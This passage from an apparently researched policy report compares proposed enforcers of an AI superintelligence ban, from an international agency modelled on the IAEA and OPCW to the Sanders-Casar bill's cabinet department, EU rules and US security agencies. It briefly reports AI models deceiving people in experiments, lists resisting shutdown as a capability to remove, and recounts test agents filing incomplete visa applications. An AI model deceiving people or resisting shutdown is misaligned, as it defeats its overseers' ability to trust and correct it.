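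The table compares the rules of the two agencies with those in the ISIA draft.

| | IAEA | OPCW | ISIA (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints the head?** | The Board, with the approval of the conference of all members, for four years | The conference of all members, on the council's recommendation, for four years, renewable once | The council, by a two-thirds vote, for four years, renewable once; it can also recall the head |
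| **Who votes on the council?** | 35 members, mostly by simple majority | 41 members, by two-thirds on matters of substance | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, mostly by simple majority |
| **Who pays?** | Members, on a scale based on the UN's, plus voluntary contributions | Members, on a scale based on the UN's, plus voluntary contributions | Members, on a scale based on the UN's, plus voluntary contributions for safety research and similar work |
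| **Who may order an inspection?** | Agency staff at declared sites; the Board can demand access elsewhere | Agency staff at declared sites; any member elsewhere, unless three-quarters of the council object | Agency staff, continuously, at declared data centres; a majority of the council elsewhere |
| **What follows a finding of non-compliance?** | The Board tells the state to comply and reports it to the Security Council; it can also cut off assistance | The conference can suspend the state's rights, recommend joint measures and refer grave cases to the UN | The council can require extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage or force |

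ISIA's permanent members would have no veto. Eight of the fifteen votes would be enough to send inspectors to a suspected site in the United States or China over that country's objection. Even if all five permanent members voted together, they could not stop the other ten from appointing a Director-General. The lack of a veto is the greatest difference from the later MIRI agreement, in which the United States and China can each block an inspection.

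ISIA would also have more control over information. It would keep the details of declared training runs from other governments unless it found a violation, whereas the technical body in the later agreement must pass everything to the US and Chinese governments. Whistleblowers could contact ISIA directly, and its analysts could prompt the council to consider an inspection without waiting for a member to complain. The agency would still rely heavily on members' satellites and spies to find hidden sites.

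Other parts of the ISIA draft are weaker. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection. A government could delay an inspection by rejecting them, although the draft tries to prevent this by having the agency and its members keep lists of approved names. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

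The staff would also be less independent than the staff of the IAEA or the OPCW. Every member country would send a representative to the division that decides which AI research to ban, and the draft includes no rule against taking instructions from governments. The draft acknowledges that it was not written by experts in international law, so a finished treaty might well add such a rule. But a government's representative would still have a motive to keep that country's best research off the banned list.

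### Why governments might believe a neutral agency

The best argument for an agency is that states are more likely to believe its findings than a rival's. If the United States accused China of running a secret project, other governments would suspect it of trying to hold back a competitor. An agency with staff from many countries would have less to gain from a false accusation, and it could apply the same tests to American and Chinese sites.

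Iran provides some evidence for this. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, after inspectors documented many years of undeclared nuclear work. Russia and China voted with the United States, although Russia was building a reactor for Iran and China was buying its oil. In December the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions.

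The inspectors gave Russia and China grounds to act without relying on American claims. American intelligence alone would probably not have persuaded them, less than four years after the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Both countries also had other reasons to cooperate, including their own dislike of nuclear proliferation.

A finding is less likely to persuade allies of the accused. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after the agency's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Russia rejected the investigators' work and opposed the suspension. The suspension passed 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, so the findings had evidently convinced many governments without close ties to either side.

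Neutrality could also make inspections easier to accept. A French laboratory would probably rather show its code to an international agency bound to secrecy than to American and Chinese officials. Governments outside the United States and China would also get a vote, which might make them more willing to give the agency customs records or access to a warehouse.

Evidence about AI could be harder to share than evidence about uranium. Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and other laboratories can repeat the test. To prove that a company trained a forbidden model, an agency might have to rely on the company's code and records of what its chips computed, both of which are valuable secrets. Under the ISIA draft, an agency that found a violation would give every member enough information to judge for itself. That would make the finding more credible, but it could also help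 other countries copy the company's work.

### Slow treaties and dependence on members

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before they signed it in January 1993, and it did not come into force until April 1997. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

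Diplomats can work faster, as they did with the IAEA, which was established about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. But if the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP chosen at the start of talks that long would have to drop to about 2 × 10²² FLOP by the end to cover the same systems. ISIA's Director-General would have emergency power to lower the threshold, but only once the agency existed.

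Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement would distract governments from action they could take now. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he calls for the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This could restrain reckless companies sooner than a treaty would, but it would not enforce a ban, because existing laws do not forbid developing superintelligence.

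According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr instead want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to sell access to their combined markets only to companies that accept testing and independent audits. The group could start without the United States or China, and AI companies would find it costly to give up so many customers. It would have much less influence over a military project with no plans to sell anything.

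ISIA would also depend on its members for money. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 per cent, so if ISIA used a similar scale, the two would provide roughly two-fifths of its income. Either could weaken the agency by paying late. IAEA and OPCW members normally lose their vote once they owe two years' contributions, but the ISIA draft has no such penalty.

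The agency could be expensive to run. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and its inspectors do not continuously monitor most nuclear sites. ISIA would continuously monitor every declared group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, as well as chip factories and some researchers. A levy on new AI chips could pay for this without annual contributions from governments, although neither the ISIA draft nor Miotti's treaty proposes such a levy.

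The agency would depend almost entirely on its members for coercion. The IAEA and the OPCW can refer serious cases to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions. To avoid this veto, the ISIA draft and the later agreement would both let states attack dangerous projects themselves. ISIA's council could condemn an unjustified attack by majority vote, even if the attacker were the United States, but the agency would have no way to stop another.

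### What the International Criminal Court suggests

Arms-control agencies mainly check what states do, but private companies do most frontier AI development. Oscar Pearce, a legal researcher at the Australian National University, therefore thinks the drafters of an AI treaty should also study the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, he concedes that the ICC is an imperfect model. It has no jurisdiction over companies, and he thinks governments are unlikely to let an international criminal court rule on AI.

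The International Criminal Court's most useful principle is probably complementarity, under which the court takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. Under a similar rule for AI, national regulators would handle most violations, and the international agency would step in when a government protected its own laboratory. The agency would have fewer cases and be easier for governments to accept, but its cases would be the hardest ones.

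Pearce also worries that a company might develop a forbidden system in one country and profit from it in another. A national regulator could not reasonably review all of a multinational's work abroad, so he sees a need for international oversight. He points to the ICC's detailed rules on cooperation, which require members to hand over suspects and evidence. An AI agency would need similar help when the data centre, the researchers and the company were all in different countries.

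An annotation to ISIA also suggests that governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence. An arrest warrant could deter people who want to travel or move to another laboratory, but it would do little to stop a training run already under way.

The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited the following year. In March 2025 the Philippines did arrest its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague, but by then his family had fallen out with his successor. A court without police can therefore succeed, but usually only when the local government wants it to.

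Neither the United States nor China belongs to the ICC, and the American government has sanctioned several of its judges. An AI agency could expect similar treatment if it accused an American company against the White House's wishes. But AI developers need a continuing supply of specialised hardware, which would give the agency an advantage over the ICC. If Taiwan and the Netherlands cooperated, it could cut off new chips without arresting anyone. They would have to be willing to defy Washington or Beijing, however, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

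### Why MIRI's later draft put two countries in charge

Two months after the book came out, MIRI published the agreement by Scher and colleagues described in the previous section. It kept most of the technical rules but replaced ISIA's council with the two-country one. Scher and colleagues expect a small council to act quickly, which would matter most if a new algorithm suddenly made the thresholds too high.

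The change also makes the plan easier for the two most important countries to accept. To join ISIA, the United States would have to let a majority of other governments decide whether inspectors could enter its secret facilities. A president would struggle to win the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for such a treaty, and China's leaders would probably object just as strongly.

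The later plan could also start sooner, because two governments can reach a bargain before the rest of the world has agreed on seats, voting rules and contributions. If the two powers can agree on a ban, waiting for a new organisation to hire and train staff might waste the years in which the ban matters most.

The drawback is that nobody else can make an official finding against either of them, whereas ISIA could have sent inspectors over their objections or recorded their refusal.

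As a compromise, Washington and Beijing could keep control of the thresholds and sanctions but let an independent inspectorate choose its own sites and publish what it finds. Its director would need a fixed term and a budget that neither government could cut, and inspections could go ahead unless most members objected, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The two governments would give up less than under ISIA, though neither could keep an embarrassing finding secret.

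## The case for a national civilian regulator

An international ban would still need national enforcement, because only governments can license companies, search buildings and imprison people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires every member to make chemical weapons a crime under its own law. A country could also ban advanced AI development without waiting for a treaty, and have a civilian regulator enforce the ban.

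The main American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both.

### What the Department of Artificial Intelligence could do

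Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Their first summary defined superintelligence to include AI that only matched people, but they had dropped that definition by 23 September. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The change was sensible, because a prosecutor could have argued that chatbots already on sale matched people at a broad range of tasks.

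The pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Alina Maria Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

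The department would monitor advanced systems from training to public use. Tom's Guide reports that it could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Officials could watch a company delete the known copies of a system, but they would struggle to confirm that no others existed.

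The threshold for the pause is fairly easy to police. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, and 16 would take about 40 years. The department could so concentrate on large data centres, whose owners need big electricity connections and usually planning permission. Unlike the MIRI inspectors, it would not have to search for small clusters.

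The permanent ban is much harder to apply because it depends on what a system can do. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits.

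This is a reasonable criticism of the list of precursors. Current models have deceived people in experiments, and almost any capable chatbot has learned some chemistry useful to a weapons designer. The department would have to decide how much deception or chemistry is too much. Its independence would matter more because it would be setting the limits as well as enforcing them.

An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would provide what Sanders and Casar call "independent scientific and technical advice". The board could embarrass the department if it ignored the evidence, especially if the board published its advice, but it could not overrule the department. The Food and Drug Administration's advisers cannot overrule it either, and in 2021 the agency approved an Alzheimer's drug that almost all of them had voted against.

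Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking the law, according to Tom's Guide. Ordinary employees do not appear to face prison, which should make them more willing to report their employers. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with the intellectual property and other assets involved in the violation.

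They could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The department might find dissolving a company too severe a penalty to use. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing the investigation into Enron, and about 28,000 Americans lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors have since been more inclined to settle with large companies. Dissolving Google would also disrupt email and search for billions of people, so officials would look for almost any alternative. Confiscating the forbidden model and the chips that trained it seems a more credible threat.

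### What cabinet rank means for independence

Cabinet rank would give the head of the department direct access to the president and equal standing with the secretaries of defence and commerce, which could matter if either secretary tried to protect a favoured AI project. A small office inside another department would have to argue its case through several layers of officials, some of whom might work closely with the companies it was investigating.

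However, the president could dismiss the secretary at will, and Congress probably could not prevent this. Congress had allowed the president to remove the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that this restriction was unconstitutional because the director ran the agency alone.

A commission would be harder for one president to take over. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Supreme Court has narrowed commissioners' legal protection from dismissal too, but a president who dismissed several at once would at least do so publicly and would usually need the Senate to confirm their replacements.

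President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but he has also rejected calls to slow its development. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill over his objections, he would choose who enforced it.

The American law on TikTok illustrates what could follow. In 2024 Congress passed a clear ban on the video app, backed by very large fines, that would apply unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, which took effect in January 2025. President Trump then in effect suspended it by ordering the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the order repeatedly for about a year while his officials negotiated a deal.

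The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would be vulnerable in a different way. A president who disliked it could end it by quickly hiring staff and issuing permissive rules, while one who wanted to stop AI altogether could prolong it for years by leaving important posts empty. Companies would then need a favour from the White House to resume work, and an administration could ask for something in return. The ban on superintelligence is more secure because only Congress could repeal it, though a president could still neglect to enforce it.

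Blaze Media's *Bern notice* makes a related objection from the right. A cabinet-level agency would decide which advanced systems could proceed, and Blaze Media considers politicisation a greater danger than incompetence. The worry applies to presidents of either party. An AI secretary could approve a supporter's model in a week and keep a critic's under review for a year, and political bias would be hard to prove.

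Congress could reduce the president's control over enforcement by letting state attorneys general bring cases. They can already sue companies under the federal law that protects children's privacy online. Voters elect most of them, and the president cannot dismiss them. If the AI ban gave them a similar power, dozens of them could sue a company even if the federal department did nothing. Few states could afford the necessary experts, but several states could share them.

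Another problem is that Sanders and Casar's one-page summary mentions no limits on what the department could do with the information it collected. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but it does not generally stop one department from passing them to another. A company's plans for its next model could therefore reach the Pentagon or the FBI.

The law on the US census is much stricter. Officials may use a person's answers only to produce statistics, and other agencies cannot obtain them even for a criminal investigation. An AI regulator would need to give prosecutors evidence of violations of the ban, but Congress could forbid it to share information for other purposes.

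Congress would also need to say whether the ban covered the armed forces, because courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. The secretary of a civilian department cannot give orders to the Pentagon, so if the military built a forbidden system, the president would have to settle the dispute between the two departments.

### Other homes for the job

Several other proposals would put AI oversight in an existing department. This would take less time than setting up a new one, but most of these proposals focus on model releases.

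In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators introduced S. 5616, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before release. The office would have checked whether a model could help someone carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Commerce has a practical advantage because it already controls exports of AI chips and knows a good deal about who buys them.

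The Commerce Department also promotes American business. Under S. 5616, the government would both address extreme risks from AI and help American industry keep its advantage over foreign adversaries. A ban would force officials to choose between these aims. Congress faced the same conflict over nuclear power, and in 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

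In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a programme in the Energy Department to test AI models. Their bill would forbid developers to release a model unless they took part in the programme and handed over the information it requested, but it would not give the programme clear power to reject a model that tested badly. Reason (2025), which opposes the bill, therefore overstates it a little in saying that developers would have to submit their models for testing and approval before deployment.

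It would instead prepare for stronger rules. The text on congress.wiki gives the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would also study whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend responses, among them nationalisation. If the government nationalised the leading projects, the regulator would be regulating projects run by its own government. The Energy Department already has a version of this conflict, since it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and would probably want advanced AI for them.

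The Great American AI Act, a draft from 2026, relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the Commerce Department formerly called the AI Safety Institute. The center tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The draft would also have private verifiers check the companies. They might recruit specialists more easily than the government, because the ordinary civil-service pay scale ends at about $200,000 a year and AI researchers often earn several times that. Verifiers can only report what they find, however, so someone else would have to stop the company.

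The EU already has a regulator that can investigate and fine AI developers. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model through direct access and inspect its source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

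The AI Office could not enforce a ban on development under current law. A developer that plans to sell a large model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will cross the AI Act's compute threshold, so officials may learn of a training run while it is underway. But the Act generally does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and it exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes. A company could train a superintelligence and use it privately outside Europe without breaking the rules.

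The table compares the main powers of these bodies.

| | Where it sits | Powers | Safeguards | Could it enforce a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026)** | New cabinet department | Approves development and release; can order changes or shutdown | Scientific advisory board; courts | Yes, within the United States |
| **S. 5616 (2024)** | Office in the Commerce Department | Reviews the most powerful models before release | Senate-confirmed head; courts | No; it reviews finished models |
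| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025)** | Programme in the Energy Department | Tests models and demands information; fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who refuse | Reports to Congress; expires after seven years unless Congress renews it | No; it tests and advises |
| **Great American AI Act (draft, 2026)** | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Sets standards and tests models, alongside private verifiers | Some checking takes place outside government | No; it tests and audits |
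| **EU AI Act (2024)** | AI Office, in the European Commission | Inspects models, can require their withdrawal and can fine developers | Confidentiality rules; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel fines | No, but it can keep a model off the European market |

Only the Sanders and Casar department could stop a company before training began. A review before release comes too late to enforce a ban on development, because the company could already be using the model to design a better one.

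Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November falls between these designs. He would give the government power to block unsafe models but would not forbid any level of AI in advance. A regulator with that power would need much of what a ban requires, including skilled staff, access to companies and legal authority to block a model, so Congress could later add a ban without creating a new body.

Under Amodei's plan, a model would presumably be legal unless officials could show that it was unsafe. They would have to use tests that are still unreliable, and the company would know the model much better than they did. Under a ban, the company could not legally build the system, however safe it seemed. Amodei also has a commercial interest in this choice, because Anthropic could keep developing and selling advanced models under his plan but not under a strict ban. His plan may still be a good one, and it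 would be easier to get through Congress.

### Why supporters want a civilian body

A civilian regulator has to justify its decisions in public and in court. American workplace safety inspectors normally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1978. A judge will usually grant one if the inspection follows a reasonable plan, even without evidence of a crime. Under a similar rule, AI inspectors could visit data centres routinely, but a court could stop them if they kept returning to a company that had criticised the president.

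Companies could also challenge the department's rules. After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a court would decide what it means for AI to exceed humans in "most domains". This would protect companies against an official who stretched the definition, but it would also let a company with good lawyers contest almost every decision about a borderline system.

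The department could act quickly despite the risk of litigation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down at once when safety requires it, and the owner can ask for a hearing afterwards. An AI regulator with the same power could halt a training run in an afternoon. If the order turned out to be wrong, the company would lose time and money but could usually resume the run from its last saved copy of the model.

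Congress can supervise a civilian department more openly than it can a spy agency. It can question the secretary on television, cut the department's budget or ask its own auditors to examine the department's work. Most of the evidence would concern private companies, and officials could publish it after removing trade secrets. Journalists and outside scientists could then check whether the department treated similar models alike. Members of Congress could misuse their oversight powers, particularly if they received donations from AI companies.

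Unlike the international agencies, the civilian department could also subpoena a company's records, question its employees under oath, and ask federal marshals to seize equipment if the company disobeyed a court. It could do this without negotiating entry or assembling a coalition. Because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, one national law would cover most of the companies closest to building superintelligence.

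### Starting at home

A national ban can come into force as soon as one legislature passes it, though that is still a high bar in Washington. The bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, had little chance in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in November. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has since called for the pause, the regulator and the permanent ban.

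Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His administration prefers voluntary measures. In June he signed an executive order under which developers can choose to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Unless he changes his mind, an American ban looks unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029.

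The department would then need time to hire people and write rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open after Congress created it in July 2010, even though its staff did not have to invent tests for a new kind of technology. The Sanders and Casar bill handles this delay well, because the pause would apply while the department prepared. A new international agency would need a similar period to recruit, which could begin only after its members had finished negotiating.

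The United States has given up a dangerous technology before without waiting for a treaty. In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. This made it easier to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. American officials had concluded that the weapons added little to a country with a nuclear arsenal, so the United States gave up less than it would under an AI ban.

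The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. Nixon's decision helped to produce the convention but did not stop the Soviet programme, and the United States did not learn the scale of that programme until defectors described it around 1990.

### The limits of a national ban

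The main objection to an American regulator is that it could not stop China. Cappelletti reports that this has been one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after the Americans stopped. If it then built superintelligence, the American ban would have achieved little.

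Some supporters of strong regulation share this concern. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone.

Sanders agrees that the United States would eventually need China's cooperation. He compares the task to nuclear arms control and points out that Ronald Reagan, a firm anti-communist, negotiated a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the new department would work on them with the State Department. But Reagan did not disarm before negotiating, and a president who had already stopped American development of advanced AI would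 have less to offer Beijing in return for China stopping too.

A domestic ban might also help in negotiations with China. Chinese leaders would find an American proposal more believable if American companies were already under a pause that only rules from a public body could end. The United States could still threaten to resume development, since Congress could repeal the ban if China refused to join. Much depends on speed, because the American lead might be gone after six months of talks.

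American law also reaches some activity abroad. The government can restrict foreign-made chips if their manufacturers used American technology, and did so against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it also barred American citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and many stopped work within days. A similar rule could prevent American researchers from joining a banned project abroad. These measures can slow a foreign developer considerably, but they do not allow an American regulator to inspect its data centres.

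Other countries could also adopt bans. Billy Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence. China already has a national body that reviews public AI services before release, the Cyberspace Administration, but it is part of both the Communist Party and the state, and no independent court supervises it. It could probably enforce a ban on Chinese companies if the leadership wanted one, but the US government would have no reason to trust its claims that it was doing so.

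National regulators would therefore need someone from outside to check them, at least in the countries with the strongest AI companies. They could still do most of the work themselves. When international chemical weapons inspectors visit an American factory, Commerce Department officials accompany them and deal with the owner. An AI department could do the same for foreign inspectors, who could use its records as a starting point.

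## The case for giving the job to security agencies

A civilian regulator can enter an American data centre with a warrant, but it has no way to look for a secret one in another country. Intelligence services and armed forces already search for hidden weapons programmes and protect classified technology, and they can act abroad at short notice. Some people therefore want security agencies to lead AI oversight, and the American and British governments have moved some way in that direction.

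### What security agencies could offer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for giving security agencies a leading role in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage to whichever country has it, and he argues that no start-up could keep it from Chinese spies. He predicts that the American government will take charge of the leading projects by about 2027 or 2028, much as it ran the wartime atomic bomb programme. He would also rather trust a government, which has courts, a legislature and a military chain of command, than a chief executive.

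Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence first rather than ban its development. But an enforcer of a ban would face the same foreign spies and handle the same secrets as a US project to build superintelligence. The deterrence plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also depend on security agencies.

The agencies' clearest advantage is finding hidden sites. Western intelligence services discovered Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow while Iran was still building it. Iran did not admit the plant's existence to the IAEA until September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it. To find a secret data centre, a spy agency could combine satellite images with intercepted messages and reports from an engineer on the site. A civilian regulator could buy the satellite images, but it could not lawfully tap a foreign ministry's phones. Spy agencies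 also miss things, including most of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

An enforcer that reviewed training runs would hold the code of every leading developer, which would make it a prime target for theft. Civilian offices have a poor record of resisting foreign hackers. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, reportedly Chinese, had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that AI companies would probably need help from the national-security community to protect their models from the most capable states. But security agencies lose secrets too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), took a huge collection of its files.

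Some tests also require classified knowledge. American law keeps nuclear weapon designs secret, and a person who has never seen one cannot reliably judge whether a model's design advice would work. Intelligence analysts may be the only people who can compare a foreign military's AI with what American companies have built.

Speed gives security agencies an advantage mainly abroad. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian company that ran online propaganda. The command might be able to interrupt a foreign training run as quickly. At home, a civilian regulator with emergency powers could act just as fast.

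### The NSA's role in testing models

In October 2024 President Biden divided the testing of AI models between civilian and security agencies. The AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, became the companies' main contact. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, took on secret tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department took on testing for nuclear risks.

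Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a larger role. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for this decision while still developing a model. They can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

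The Commerce Department helps to design the test, but the NSA makes the formal decision, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Commerce is not among the bodies that the NSA's director is supposed to consult before deciding.

The NSA can do little with its decision, because designating a model does not make it illegal and a developer can decline to take part. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), thinks this is as far as a president can go without Congress. He sees no obvious basis in existing national-security law for compelling companies to submit their models. The test also would not suit a ban on superintelligence, because it measures only cyber capabilities, and a model could be expert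 at hacking but far worse than people at other tasks.

It is also unclear whether the government has enough specialists. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber-insurance company Cowbell, told SecureWorld that he does not know which agency could evaluate new models as fast as companies produce them. He suggests an independent body that draws money and experts from the AI companies while the government keeps the regulatory authority. The nuclear industry set up a similar body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Gupta's proposal would help with recruitment but would leave the testers dependent on the companies they test.

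### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy as chair of the new Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

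The Force does not enforce a ban, and its chairman, Jay Clayton, opposes even a pause. He calls AI a "national security issue" and argues that other countries would keep developing it if America stopped, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Trump said the Force would keep America the world leader in AI.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day term that ends around 12 February 2027. By then it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers at its first meeting. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Force did not discuss new laws or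 rules at the meeting.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the science advisers, is leading the study. He is friendlier to a slowdown than Clayton. But KUNR reports that he told AI companies to stop pretending they need permission to slow down, and a voluntary slowdown would have no enforcer.

Clayton has compared the government to a "cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He was discussing a case in which AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems, and the Force is considering whether to make companies report such incidents. The comparison overstates the Force's powers, because the Force can criticise a company but cannot search its offices or fine it. Clayton said the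 FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

The Force has since worked mainly on incident reporting. On 12 November its members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and others to report AI-powered attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the Force as a group of advisers.

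The Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, is closer to an enforcer. It coordinates the department's AI cases, and its members include the FBI and the National Security Division. Prosecutors should notify it, if it asks, before filing charges or settling a case, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it also gives the attorney general's office an early chance to discourage a case against a favoured company.

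The prosecutors target people who misuse AI, such as fraudsters and hackers working for foreign states. Training a powerful model is still legal. The task force also advises on legislation, aiming to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", as The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry and planned closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber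 Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

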